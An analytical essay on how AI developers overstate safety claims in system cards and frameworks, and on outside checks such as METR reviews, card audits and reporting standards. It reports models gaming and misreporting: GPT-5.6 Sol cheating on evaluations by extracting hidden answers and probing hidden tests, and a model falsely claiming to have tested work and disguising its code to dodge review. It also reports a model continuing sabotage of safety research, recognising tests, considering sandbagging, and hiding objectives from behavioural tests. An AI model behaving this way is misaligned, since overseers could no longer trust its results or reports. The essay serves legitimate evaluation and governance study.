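# Institutional checks against overclaiming in AI developers' safety communications

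## What counts as an overclaim and where AI developers make safety claims

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other developers of large AI models publish a lot about what their models can do and how safe they are. This includes safety claims, in which the developer says that a model lacks a dangerous capability, that a safeguard works, or that the remaining risk is acceptable. Customers, investors and legislators rely on these claims, but most of them cannot repeat the tests because the developer holds much of the evidence.

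An overclaim is a published statement that is stronger, broader or more certain than its evidence supports. It need not be a lie, and it can even turn out to be true, as when a developer calls a model harmless on thin evidence and the model happens to be harmless. A claim that proves wrong is not an overclaim if the evidence at the time supported it.

### The documents and who approves them

The best-known document is the system card (some developers call it a "model card"), which a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, safeguards and limits. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) is more than seventy pages long, covers topics from gory content to biological weapons, and summarises tests by outside organisations. Cards differ a lot between companies. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-5.6* (2026), found this one "a light read" because OpenAI leaves out many things that Anthropic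 includes.

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities trigger which safeguards. A threshold is the level of capability at which the policy requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for each kind of risk. A model reaches "High" if it significantly increases an existing route to severe harm, and "Critical" if it could open a new one. Staff compile test results into an internal report, a Safety Advisory Group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision on deployment. The company may redact or summarise what it publishes. It is less clear who does the underlying work today. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had split up the team that assessed catastrophic risks. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026)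 reports that OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said that the research leaders for each risk area report to a single head of safety.

A risk report is a periodic document in which a developer argues how large the catastrophic risks from its models are. Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), commits the company to producing one every three to six months. Anthropic's specialists draft the report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then approve it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to oversee the company's mission, normally see the report after that approval. They have to approve it only when Anthropic relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that its models add little to the danger that other companies' models already pose.

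Outside review of a risk report is required only if the report covers "highly capable" models and the public version omits too much for a reader to judge the conclusions. The research institute GovAI calls the first condition "a very high bar" in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026). The trust can also ask for a review, and METR, a US nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, has reviewed some of Anthropic's reports. Still, at both companies the people who give final approval to a safety claim usually run the business that the claim affects.

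Blog posts, launch announcements and executives' social media posts present the same claims to many more readers, often in a sentence or two and without the tables. Developers also write documents for regulators. In May 2026, *OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026) announced a separate document on how the company's practices fit California and EU law. OpenAI kept the Preparedness Framework as its main policy.

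### Four steps from a test to a headline

A safety claim usually passes through four steps. Testers take a measurement, then infer from it what the model can or cannot do. The developer draws a conclusion about risk, and somebody summarizes it in a launch announcement, the opening lines of a system card or a newspaper story. The claim can go beyond the evidence at any step.

Ordinary flaws in a test for dangerous skills can lower a model's score and make the model seem safer than it is. OpenAI replaced one of its self-improvement tests for GPT-5.6 after a review found that it included problems no model could solve under the test conditions. In an October 2024 entry still on its *Responsible Scaling Policy* updates page (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's best performance, such as letting it try several times and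 keeping the best answer. Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had substantially underestimated the model.

Inferring a model's abilities from a test score is harder, because the score covers only the tasks in the test. OpenAI's framework treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's abilities, since better tools may later draw out more. A failed test therefore does not establish that the model lacks the ability. It is also easy to infer too much from a success. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models, did well at speeding up the training of a small language model, but OpenAI noted in the card that this does not show it can run training at the scale of a frontier laboratory. Success at tasks that a computer can grade also may not carry over to tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable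 Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of the results useful.

A conclusion about risk also requires judgment. One of Anthropic's thresholds is met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. No benchmark measures that, so somebody has to judge it from partial evidence. A developer overclaims if it presents that judgment as a test result. Anthropic acknowledged the role of judgment in February 2026, when it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier threshold for automated AI research. It wrote that ruling the threshold out required assessments "more subjective than we would like", and it published a separate report on sabotage risk so as not to rely on those assessments alone.

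Wording can also make a decline in safety sound smaller than it is. OpenAI tested whether its models avoid overwriting a user's data, and wrote that GPT-5.6 Sol "remains strong", with a score slightly below its predecessor's. The score fell from 0.88 for GPT-5.5 to 0.83 for Sol. If the scores are shares of cases, failures rose from 12 to 17 per hundred, an increase of about 40%. OpenAI printed the table under the sentence, so readers of the card can check the wording against the scores, but a summary that repeats only "remains strong" removes that check.

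### GPT-5.6 Sol: one test and three numbers

METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows all four steps at work. METR lives mainly on donations and takes no money from AI companies, though it uses free access that they provide. Its best-known measure is the 50% time horizon, which it introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). This is the length of task, counted in the time a skilled human needs, at which a model succeeds half the time. METR times people on each task, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve on which success becomes less likely as tasks get longer:

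P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human needs for the task, β sets how steeply success falls off, and h is the time horizon, the value of t at which the probability of success is one half. For a strong model, the estimate of h depends heavily on the longest tasks, because those are where it begins to fail. The suite has over 100 coding tasks, which take a person from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* (2026). If a model hardly fails even on the long tasks, the curve crosses one half at a task length longer than any in the suite, and h is an extrapolation.

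*Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol* (METR, 2026) reports that the model cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies that the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that stated the expected answer. In others, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same harness, the software that lets a model take actions. METR then calculated Sol's time horizon in three ways.

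| How METR scored the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| As successes | more than 270 hours | not given |
| Left out altogether | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |

The first two estimates come from the same runs but differ by a factor of at least about 24. None of the three rules is obviously right. Scoring a cheat as a failure assumes that the model could not have solved the task honestly, and scoring it as a success gives credit for work the model avoided. Leaving the attempts out left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks, and the resulting interval extended to more than five years of full-time work.

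METR declined to infer a capability from any of this and wrote that none of the numbers was a robust measurement. It still judged that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which together led it to believe that Sol was not far beyond existing models. This argument is reasonable, and METR was open about it, but the conclusion relies partly on figures from the company under evaluation and hardly at all on the test METR set out to run.

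OpenAI's account in the system card is mostly fair. It links to METR's page and repeats that the result was not robust. But it leaves out all three figures in hours, calls the rate of cheating "unusually high" where METR had called it the highest among comparable public models, and adds its own explanation that the behaviour may come from training the model to be persistent. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI states that Sol does not reach even the High threshold for self-improvement. METR's published conclusion concerned the Critical threshold, which is much higher, so the stronger claim rests on OpenAI's own tests.

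The press erred in the other direction. The headline of The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* (2026) continues "more than any model before it". METR had limited that comparison to public models and to one harness. The headline omits both limits, though the article does mention that the comparison covers only public models. Someone selling the model could have advertised 270 hours, and someone arguing against regulation could have quoted 11.3 hours. Either would have been overclaiming, even if they cited METR accurately.

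METR has since added much longer tasks to its suite. Even so, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are "getting harder to measure".

### Why a developer might overclaim

Developers' safety frameworks create an incentive to overstate safety. Under OpenAI's rules, a model that reaches the High threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, so finding that a model is below the threshold removes a possible cause of delay. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that safety work can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities".

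One recent charge of overclaiming concerns promises about future safeguards more than claims about a particular model. Anthropic had committed to reducing the risk from its own models to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. It dropped that unconditional commitment in version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in February 2026, arguing that a developer who paused alone might leave the world less safe. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), charged that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions.

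Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, had expected such a reaction. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he pointed out that the company could always revise the policy and that the text had always included this caveat, but he granted that readers could easily get the impression of a binding commitment. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post recalled Anthropic employees calling the policy a binding commitment and inviting outsiders to hold the company to it. This is one person's memory of private conversations. If it is accurate, the employees overclaimed when they described the policy, even though its text included the caveat.

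Customers and investors pay for capability, and the pressure to overstate it grows when a company sells shares to the public, as Anthropic recently did. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticizes researchers, engineers and businesspeople for repeatedly reposting METR's chart of time horizons, often to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of the world's office workers. METR does not endorse that reading. In a January 2026 note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) called speculation about horizons of months or years "fraught", partly because its tasks are self-contained while most human work of that length requires collaboration. To avoid relying on a single impressive number, OpenAI publishes curves that show how a model's score changes with the amount of reasoning it does.

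Brian Merchant argued in a March 2023 Los Angeles Times column, *Afraid of AI?*, that danger can also be a selling point, because a company that warns the world about its own product is also telling business customers how powerful the product is. In October of that year, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of lobbying for rules that would leave a few companies in control of AI. Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, rejected this in a CNBC interview and argued that it was better to discuss regulation before the dangers arrived. Anthropic presents publishing alarming findings as a duty, and promises in its policy to investigate the case for risk and share what it finds.

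Motives are hard to prove, but outsiders can compare a warning with its evidence. OpenAI opens the GPT-5.6 card by calling the models "a meaningful step up in cybersecurity capability", which is both a warning and a boast. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, supported the claim. Sol, one of the models, completed a simulated attack on a corporate network in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. The security company Irregular, using different tests, rated Sol "on-par or slightly stronger". OpenAI's opening claim fits the first result much better than the second, though the company reported both.

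### Four questions to ask of any check

Journals, regulators, auditors and courts check claims in very different ways, but their methods can be compared on four points: whether the check happens before or after publication, what evidence the checker sees, who controls what the checker publishes, and what happens when a claim fails.

A check before release can change a claim's wording before people read and repeat it. But even an honest checker is limited by the evidence available to it. METR examined Sol before release and had more access than the public gets, including to a version of the model without its usual safeguards and to the raw text of its reasoning. It still could not establish whether future models might learn to evade OpenAI's internal monitoring, because that would have required deep access to the company's systems.

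A developer can control publication of a review through a redaction right, which lets it remove confidential passages, or a veto, which lets it stop publication altogether. In June 2026, OpenAI's power over METR's post lay between the two. Its communications and legal teams had to approve the post, and it had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR reports that both sides understood OpenAI's check as a search for confidential material, and that METR changed none of its conclusions as a result. METR's account is the only public evidence for this, and METR itself warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

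The consequences of a failed claim can range from none to a public correction to a fine or lawsuit. METR could publish its doubts about Sol, but in its account of the evaluation it mentions no power to make OpenAI correct a statement or delay a release.

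## What outside readers could verify in published system cards

Anyone can read a system card without the developer's permission and publish their findings without its approval. This makes reading system cards the easiest outside check and one of the most independent. But it happens after release, and readers see only the evidence the developer chose to include. Several researchers have tried to measure how much readers can verify from that evidence.

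### How many claims a reader can check

Two short studies from the 2026 meeting of ICML, a large machine-learning conference, examined published claims one at a time. In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury tested whether an outsider could confirm each of 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 developers, using only the information released with it. On a six-field rubric for reproducibility, only 21% of the claims (about 13) were directly verifiable. The others failed mainly because the wording was ambiguous, the developer had not fully described the test procedure, or outsiders lacked access to something the test depended on. The study was a proof of concept with a small sample. Even if the 61 claims were a random draw, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 13% to 33%.

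Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance* examined a larger and more mixed set of 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment, taken from 68 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and 24 reports from HELM, a Stanford benchmarking project. Mahule rated each claim on a three-point scale aligned with OECD policy. Overall, 38.1% of claims were well supported, 20.1% were unsubstantiated, and about 42% fell in between. Among safety claims, 26.3% were well supported and 28.1% were unsubstantiated. Mahule also resampled the data to see how much the overall well-supported share depended on the particular claims in the set, which gave a range of 33.5% to 42.8%. That range does not account for the chance that another rater would have scored the same claims differently.

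Chaudhury's 21% and Mahule's 38.1% measure different things. Chaudhury asked whether an outsider could check a claim, while Mahule asked how well the disclosure supported it. A developer can support a claim well, with a table and a description of the test, and still withhold the prompts needed to rerun it. Chaudhury also looked at what frontier developers publish about their own models, but Mahule's documents included HELM reports, which developers did not write. It is safer to compare claims within Mahule's study, where safety claims did worse than claims in general on the same scale.

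Neither study shows that the unverifiable claims are false, or even that they are overclaims, because the developer may have good evidence that it keeps private.

The published record on GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, has examples of all three of Chaudhury's failures. *Safety First! Modelling Requirements from GPT-5 System Card using Lightweight Safety Models* (Khuu, Lacroix and colleagues, 2026) documents the ambiguous wording. It collected 74 claims from the system card and inferred 22 requirements that the claims seemed meant to satisfy. One requirement, on users who become emotionally dependent on the model, came from a statement about future research and described no measurable behaviour. The evidence was also very uneven, with 29 of the 74 claims about biological and chemical risk and one about fairness.

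Missing test details are even more common. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) gathered 213 published results for GPT-5 and found that 95% lacked at least one of two basic settings, the randomness of the output and its maximum length. Other organisations published 186 of the results, so OpenAI isn't responsible for all the omissions. On one mathematics benchmark, three organisations reported scores ranging from 84.7% to 98.9%.

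Unclear model names can keep outside readers from checking a safety score. OpenAI's system card reported scores for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", but the company offers outside developers dated versions of the model, and *Silent Updates* (2026) points out that the card does not match the scores to any of them. An auditor who reruns a test and gets a worse score can't tell whether OpenAI's figure was wrong or the model had changed.

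### Simula's reading of the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card

A count treats every claim alike, so it can miss a card whose individual statements are accurate but whose overall impression is too rosy. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, looked for this problem. The card covers one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards, while Claude Mythos 5 lacks some of those safeguards and is available only to a few vetted partners. Simula's researchers did not test either form. They compared the card's transparency and verifiability with those of four earlier Anthropic cards and of cards from OpenAI and Google.

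Simula found that outsiders could not reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest benchmark results. Some depended on the company's internal test software or proprietary methods, and others on very large computing budgets or settings that the public service does not offer. Simula found similar practices at OpenAI and Google. It credited Anthropic with disclosing more than those companies about how its model compares with others and about contamination, the leaking of test answers into training data. But it found that Anthropic had stopped disclosing some details about contamination.

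Outside testers had trouble even with the public version. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the safeguards blocked some test prompts, so evaluators had to count a failure or let an older model answer instead. Anthropic had not released Mythos 5 publicly, so only testers it gave access to could examine it. By the time Simula published its analysis, Anthropic had shut down both models for all users to comply with a US export-control order.

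Simula's most serious criticism is that Anthropic reported declines in safety "quietly beneath a reassuring headline". Its main example is a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which, according to Simula, Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older models to compromise safety research. The figures are in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). In one version of the test, the institute set Mythos 5 to work on safety research, and the model never sabotaged it. In the other, the testers gave the model a record in which it had apparently already begun to sabotage the research, and watched whether it continued. Mythos 5 did so 14% of the time, compared with 2% for Claude Mythos Preview and 1% for two other earlier models. The sevenfold difference is therefore between Mythos 5 and Claude Mythos Preview in the second version only, and Simula's summary overstates the result by leaving out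 that condition.

Still, Simula has a point about emphasis. It called the increase noteworthy, though it was unsure what the increase meant for real use. In the executive summary, Anthropic described the model's behaviour as "roughly comparable" to one predecessor and slightly behind another, and did not mention the 14% figure, which appears on page 130. The criticism is less fair on self-harm, where Simula also found a decline, because Anthropic did admit "some regressions" there in the executive summary.

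Simula also objected to a safeguard that lowered the model's performance on advanced tasks without telling users. Anthropic recorded in the card's changelog that it replaced its safeguard against frontier AI development on June 11, two days after publication. Under the new safeguard, an older model takes over and app users get a notice. Dated notes like this matter to anyone auditing from the text, and not every developer marks its edits.

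### What a grade measures

Few people will read a system card of more than 300 pages, so several groups summarize companies' disclosures as grades. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is probably the most detailed of these assessments. The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, using public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven experts graded each company from A to F in each domain, weighting the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades. In the Summer 2026 edition, Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

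The letter grades are less exact than they look. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C with a score of 2.28, when a C+ starts at 2.3 on the US scale that the index uses. If one of the seven reviewers had graded OpenAI a single step higher throughout, it would have kept its C+. Readers can't see how far the reviewers disagreed, because the individual grades are confidential.

A bigger problem is that much of the index rewards disclosure. Information sharing has ten indicators, more than any other domain, and they include publishing a model's standing instructions and answering the institute's survey. Anthropic got its best grade in this domain, a B+, compared with a D+ for existential safety. The index also uses independent safety benchmarks and companies' records of serious incidents, and its reviewers criticised Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI for reassuring public messages that did not match their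 conduct. But no indicator measures whether the claims in a system card go beyond the evidence for them, so a company could publish a great deal, overclaim in much of it, and still do well on information sharing.

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) discusses the danger of "safetywashing", in which a company looks safe because it discloses a lot or meets formal metrics that do little for actual safety.

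Scores based on public disclosure can also be too low, because companies may not disclose everything they do. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping promises they made to the US government in 2023. On protecting model weights, the files that would let a thief run the model, the average score was 17% and eleven companies got zero. Some of the eleven may have poor security, while others may have good security but withhold the details to avoid helping attackers.

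I would use these indexes to find out which companies publish almost nothing. They are a poor guide to whether a particular claim is true, and they go out of date quickly. For example, the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for its index on June 3, six days before Anthropic published the system card that Simula audited.

### Proposed reporting standards

If developers disclose the wrong things, one remedy is to specify what they should disclose. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard form for reporting the context of an evaluation. The form covers who the evaluators were, what they evaluated and how, what access and resources they had, who chose and paid them, and whether anyone reviewed the work. Throughout, evaluators should justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations.

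They then scored 20 reports from 2023 to 2025 on each item, from 0 for no information to 2 for a full account. The average was 0.86. Reports averaged 1.25 on what was tested and 1.30 on limitations, but only 0.35 on access and 0.15 on selection and payment. These gaps matter for overclaiming, since "experts found no serious risk" means much less if the experts had two days and the developer picked them. But an audit card measures how thoroughly evaluators report, not how well they test. An evaluator who had no outside review would get full marks on that item for disclosing and justifying its absence.

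*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) goes further and ties the evidence required to the strength of the claim. NeurIPS is another leading machine-learning conference. The paper argues that in most of machine learning, more important results require more disclosure, while for safety claims about the most capable models the reverse is often true. It distinguishes five types of claim, each requiring different material.

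| Type of claim | Example | What a checker needs | What is usually missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness evaluation | The model refuses 94% of harmful prompts in a benchmark | Prompts, judging procedure, model version, scoring rubric | Prompts, instructions to raters, reason for the pass mark |
| Alignment improvement | Training cuts toxic output by 80% | Training settings, the reward model that scored outputs in training, test pipeline, the original model | Reward model and pipeline |
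| Red-team summary | Outside experts found no significant help with weapons | Test protocol, definition of "significant" and the reason for it, scope of the tests | Protocol and reason for the threshold |
| Controllability | The model refuses 99% of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round its safeguards | The jailbreaks, the written principles behind its training, rubric, model version | Jailbreaks and rubric |
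| Risk summary | The model poses low risk to critical infrastructure | Scope, method, raters' qualifications, scoring criteria | A clear method and independent access |

Developers can't publish all of this, because a test of whether a model helps with bioweapons may itself be dangerous. Vishwarupe and colleagues therefore propose three levels of disclosure. The material would be public by default. If publishing it would create a real risk, a confidential panel of academics and staff from government AI institutes would examine it and publish a statement on whether it was adequate. If even the panel couldn't see the material, the paper could still mention the result as context, but not as evidence that a model is below a threshold or ready for release. Each paper would also list every safety claim it makes and state which version of the model was tested, in what setting, and how uncertain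 the result is.

One objection is that companies would stop submitting papers and publish their claims on their own websites instead. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies want the prestige of peer review, and that if a company can't show its evidence even in confidence, readers learn something about the claim. This reply works for papers but does little for system cards, which developers already publish on their own websites without peer review. The panel would also start with at most five papers per conference. The list of claims is probably the most useful part for now, because a developer could add one to a system card without anyone's permission.

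### Checking one sentence

On automated AI research, Anthropic wrote in the executive summary of the June card that the model "remains well below the capability level of our human engineers" and that its capabilities "are on the expected trendline of improvement". This sentence is important because a model that could replace Anthropic's researchers must meet stricter requirements under the company's safety framework. Of the claim types in the table, it is closest to a risk summary. Anthropic gives three main reasons for the claim.

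| Anthropic's grounds | What a reader would need to check them |
|---|---|
| After extensive internal use, the model does not seem close to replacing its researchers and engineers, and five examples show where it fell short | A definition of "capability level", the number and kinds of tasks, how Anthropic chose the examples, and how often its engineers make the same mistakes |
| Its capability index shows no sign of the runaway acceleration that would cause concern | Scores for earlier models, the fitted trend with its margin of error, and which trend counts as "expected" |
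| METR's testing was consistent with the conclusion | Which version METR tested, with what access, and METR's conclusion in its own words |

In Anthropic's examples, the model reported a software release as healthy without checking properly, said it had tested some work end to end when it had not, and tried to pass off its code as a human's to avoid a second review. These examples show that the model makes such mistakes, but human engineers also sometimes say they tested something when they hadn't. To show that the model is "well below" human engineers, Anthropic would have to compare how often each makes such mistakes.

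Without any private data, a reader can check whether the summary matches the rest of the card. Here the match isn't quite exact. In the detailed section, Anthropic wrote that the model does not seem close to replacing its staff, "especially relatively senior ones". The summary omits both "seem" and the mention of seniority. Anthropic also reports in the detailed section that the model's score "departs from the historical capability-over-time trend", by about as much as Mythos Preview's did. This is hard to reconcile with the summary's phrase "on the expected trendline", unless Anthropic had come to expect the departure after Mythos Preview.

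The conclusion may still have been right. But Anthropic could have made a weaker claim that fit its stated grounds better: that its staff judged the model unable to replace its senior researchers, and that the company had seen no sustained doubling of its pace of progress because of AI. Readers could not confirm even that claim without records of internal use, which they don't have. Reviewers with access to non-public evidence, such as METR, can verify more.

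### Claims that behavioural tests cannot settle

Some researchers think that better reporting would not help with the most important claims. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that watching what a model does can never establish that it has no hidden objective. If a model hides its objective during tests, it leaves the same record as a model that never had one. Bayes' rule makes the point precisely:

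odds of a hidden objective after testing = odds before testing × P(clean record | hidden objective) / P(clean record | no hidden objective)

If a model with a hidden objective would behave perfectly in every test, clean results are equally likely whether or not the model has one. The likelihood ratio is 1, so even a thousand clean tests don't change the odds of a hidden objective. Publishing every prompt and rubric would let others repeat the tests, but they would get the same uninformative result.

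A test by the UK institute makes this worry plausible. When asked to tell real deployment data from synthetic copies, Mythos 5 was right 84% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The institute warned in the card that it could not be confident good behaviour in its tests would carry over to real use. The problem can affect capability tests too. Anthropic saw a version of Mythos 5 without its usual safeguards consider underperforming on a small fraction of sensitive biology tasks, though it judged this did not significantly affect its conclusions.

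I think the argument is right about the extreme case but easy to stretch too far. The fraction equals 1 only if the model never slips. If a model with a hidden objective would give itself away in half of all test programmes, one clean programme halves the odds that the model has one. The strength of this evidence depends on how often such a model would slip, which the clean record doesn't show. Seth and Sankarapu accept behavioural tests as sufficient for measuring bias and robustness and for showing that a model has a capability, but to rule out deception or hidden objectives, they also want evidence from inside the model. They cite an experiment in which simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. But such methods need access that outside readers lack, and Seth and Sankarapu do not think the field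 is mature enough to close the gap alone.

Reporting standards can stop a developer from presenting a clean test record as proof that a model is honest, though they can't make the record proof. With the right materials, outsiders could check the claim "We found no deception in these tests", but not the broader claim "the model is not deceptive".

Overall judgments of risk also depend on this kind of evidence. In the June card, Anthropic called the risk from misaligned behaviour by its models "very low". It raised this to "low" in the card for the next versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, because disclosures of recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made the company less certain. Readers could not have worked that out from the June card.

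## Review before publication: OpenAI's gpt-oss tests and company approval of research

Reviewers brought in before release can change the tests behind a safety claim as well as its wording. Before OpenAI released the model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it asked outsiders to criticise its safety tests. It then published a list of what it had done with their advice, which gave the public more to check than most reviews of this kind do.

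### What OpenAI was trying to show

gpt-oss-120b is an open-weight model, which means that anyone can download it, run it and retrain it. OpenAI can add safeguards to ChatGPT or ban a user, but it can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. So it isn't enough to show that the released version refuses dangerous requests, because someone could train the refusals away.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI researchers Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested gpt-oss using a method they call malicious fine-tuning. They trained the model to stop refusing, then to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker with technical skill and perhaps millions of dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They then compared the retrained model with other open models and with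 OpenAI's own o3, which the company had already judged to be below its High threshold in both areas.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that even the retrained model did not reach High. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The conclusion depends on how much effort OpenAI put into the retraining, since a half-hearted attempt would also have produced a weak model and a reassuring result. Outside critics could help most by looking for ways to make the retraining more effective.

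### How the review worked

The reviewers were METR, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang. OpenAI sent them an early draft of the paper and non-public details of the training data, and held a one-hour question session with the researchers who wrote it. According to METR's account, the material also included transcripts and preliminary results from a different model, o4-mini, which OpenAI had already retrained in the same way. METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. OpenAI's researchers and its Safety Advisory Group received the recommendations, and OpenAI had the reviewers' advice before it ran the experiments on gpt-oss-120b.

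This order is a strength because the reviewers criticised the method before they could know whether the final result would suit OpenAI, and while OpenAI still had time to act on their feedback.

But the review's scope was narrow. OpenAI accepted recommendations only if they concerned catastrophic risk, would improve the tests or add new ones, and could be carried out in 14 business days with data it could obtain. An earlier version of its guidelines had also invited advice on safeguards. OpenAI did not ask METR whether to release the model. It also did not ask about attackers with more resources, or about a biology start-up that retrains the model for its own work and then publishes the result.

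The limit of 14 business days probably ruled out the most direct evidence, a trial with novices, because such a trial would be hard to design, approve and run in that time. OpenAI defines High by how much a model helps novices, but most of its biology tests ask the model questions and compare its answers with those of experts.

### What changed in the evidence

METR thought OpenAI had at least partly addressed all six urgent recommendations.

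| METR's urgent recommendation | What OpenAI did, according to METR |
|---|---|
| Check ProtocolQA, a test of finding mistakes in laboratory protocols | Fixed a version that had overestimated performance and reran all the models |
| Retrain the model on material closer to that test | Added training data on finding errors in protocols |
| Show whether scores rise when the model gets more computing time per question | Published this for one evaluation |
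| State what resources the imagined attacker has | Described them in the paper |
| Separate refusals from lack of ability | Reported results for a version trained only to stop refusing |
| Publish and justify clear criteria for High | Explained why it used ProtocolQA, but did not publish the criteria |

Distinguishing refusals from inability matters because both can produce the same score. The released gpt-oss-120b scored zero on one set of biology questions because it refused to answer them, but after retraining it did better than the human experts.

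METR concentrated on ProtocolQA because o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on the other three biology tests. If OpenAI had trained gpt-oss too little on protocols, that could have explained the model's only below-expert result. The version retrained with extra protocol data still scored below the experts. It also scored below o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests, and led by one point on the exception.

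The review therefore gave OpenAI better evidence for the same conclusion. This result is consistent with the conclusion being right, but also with the review's scope being too narrow to challenge it. The public also can't tell which improvements OpenAI would have made without the review.

### Reading the adoption log

OpenAI listed its responses in an appendix to the model card. It counted 22 recommendations from all the reviewers and said it had acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that reviewers had called urgent. It explained why it turned down the other three urgent ones. One reviewer, for instance, wanted OpenAI to drop ProtocolQA from its thresholds because the test covers real laboratory troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept the test because no other gave the same safety signal, and said broader changes to its criteria were out of scope for this release.

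This is much better than a sentence thanking outside experts for their feedback, but the numbers are hard to reconcile. METR wrote that, according to the card, OpenAI adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations. The card has no separate count for METR, and METR's table adds up to eight. If METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations, the other reviewers made five. Yet METR marked only six of its recommendations as urgent, which leaves six urgent ones for the others, more than they made in total. Perhaps OpenAI merged or split some recommendations. A log listing each recommendation with a number and its author would have avoided the problem.

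The log also doesn't include OpenAI's reasons for rejecting eight of the less urgent recommendations. METR says OpenAI gave it those reasons, but readers can't evaluate them.

One entry in OpenAI's log seems to be an overclaim itself. Under implemented recommendations, the company wrote that it had "clarified the preparedness criteria". METR, which had asked for the criteria, counted that recommendation as only partly addressed. Readers would have no reason to doubt the entry from the log alone, but they can see the disagreement because METR published its own account.

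### Why an unpublished threshold can't discipline a claim

When METR first asked how OpenAI decides that a model is High, the company described a holistic process that weighs test results, threat models, safeguards and other factors. When METR asked again after the paper came out, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. Pre-registering a threshold means setting it before seeing the results. OpenAI did not tell METR what the thresholds were, why it had chosen them or how it had registered them.

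In the gpt-oss model card, OpenAI compared the models with people on several biology tests, but it used different standards of human performance for different tests.

| Test | Human score for comparison | Result for the models |
|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | Average, 40% | All above |
| Tacit laboratory knowledge | 80th percentile of experts, 63% | All above |
| Tacit laboratory knowledge | Consensus of experts, 80% | All below or level |
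| ProtocolQA | Median expert, 42% | All below |
| ProtocolQA | Consensus of experts, 54% | All below |
| TroubleshootingBench, a new test of protocol errors | 80th percentile of experts, 36.4% | All below |

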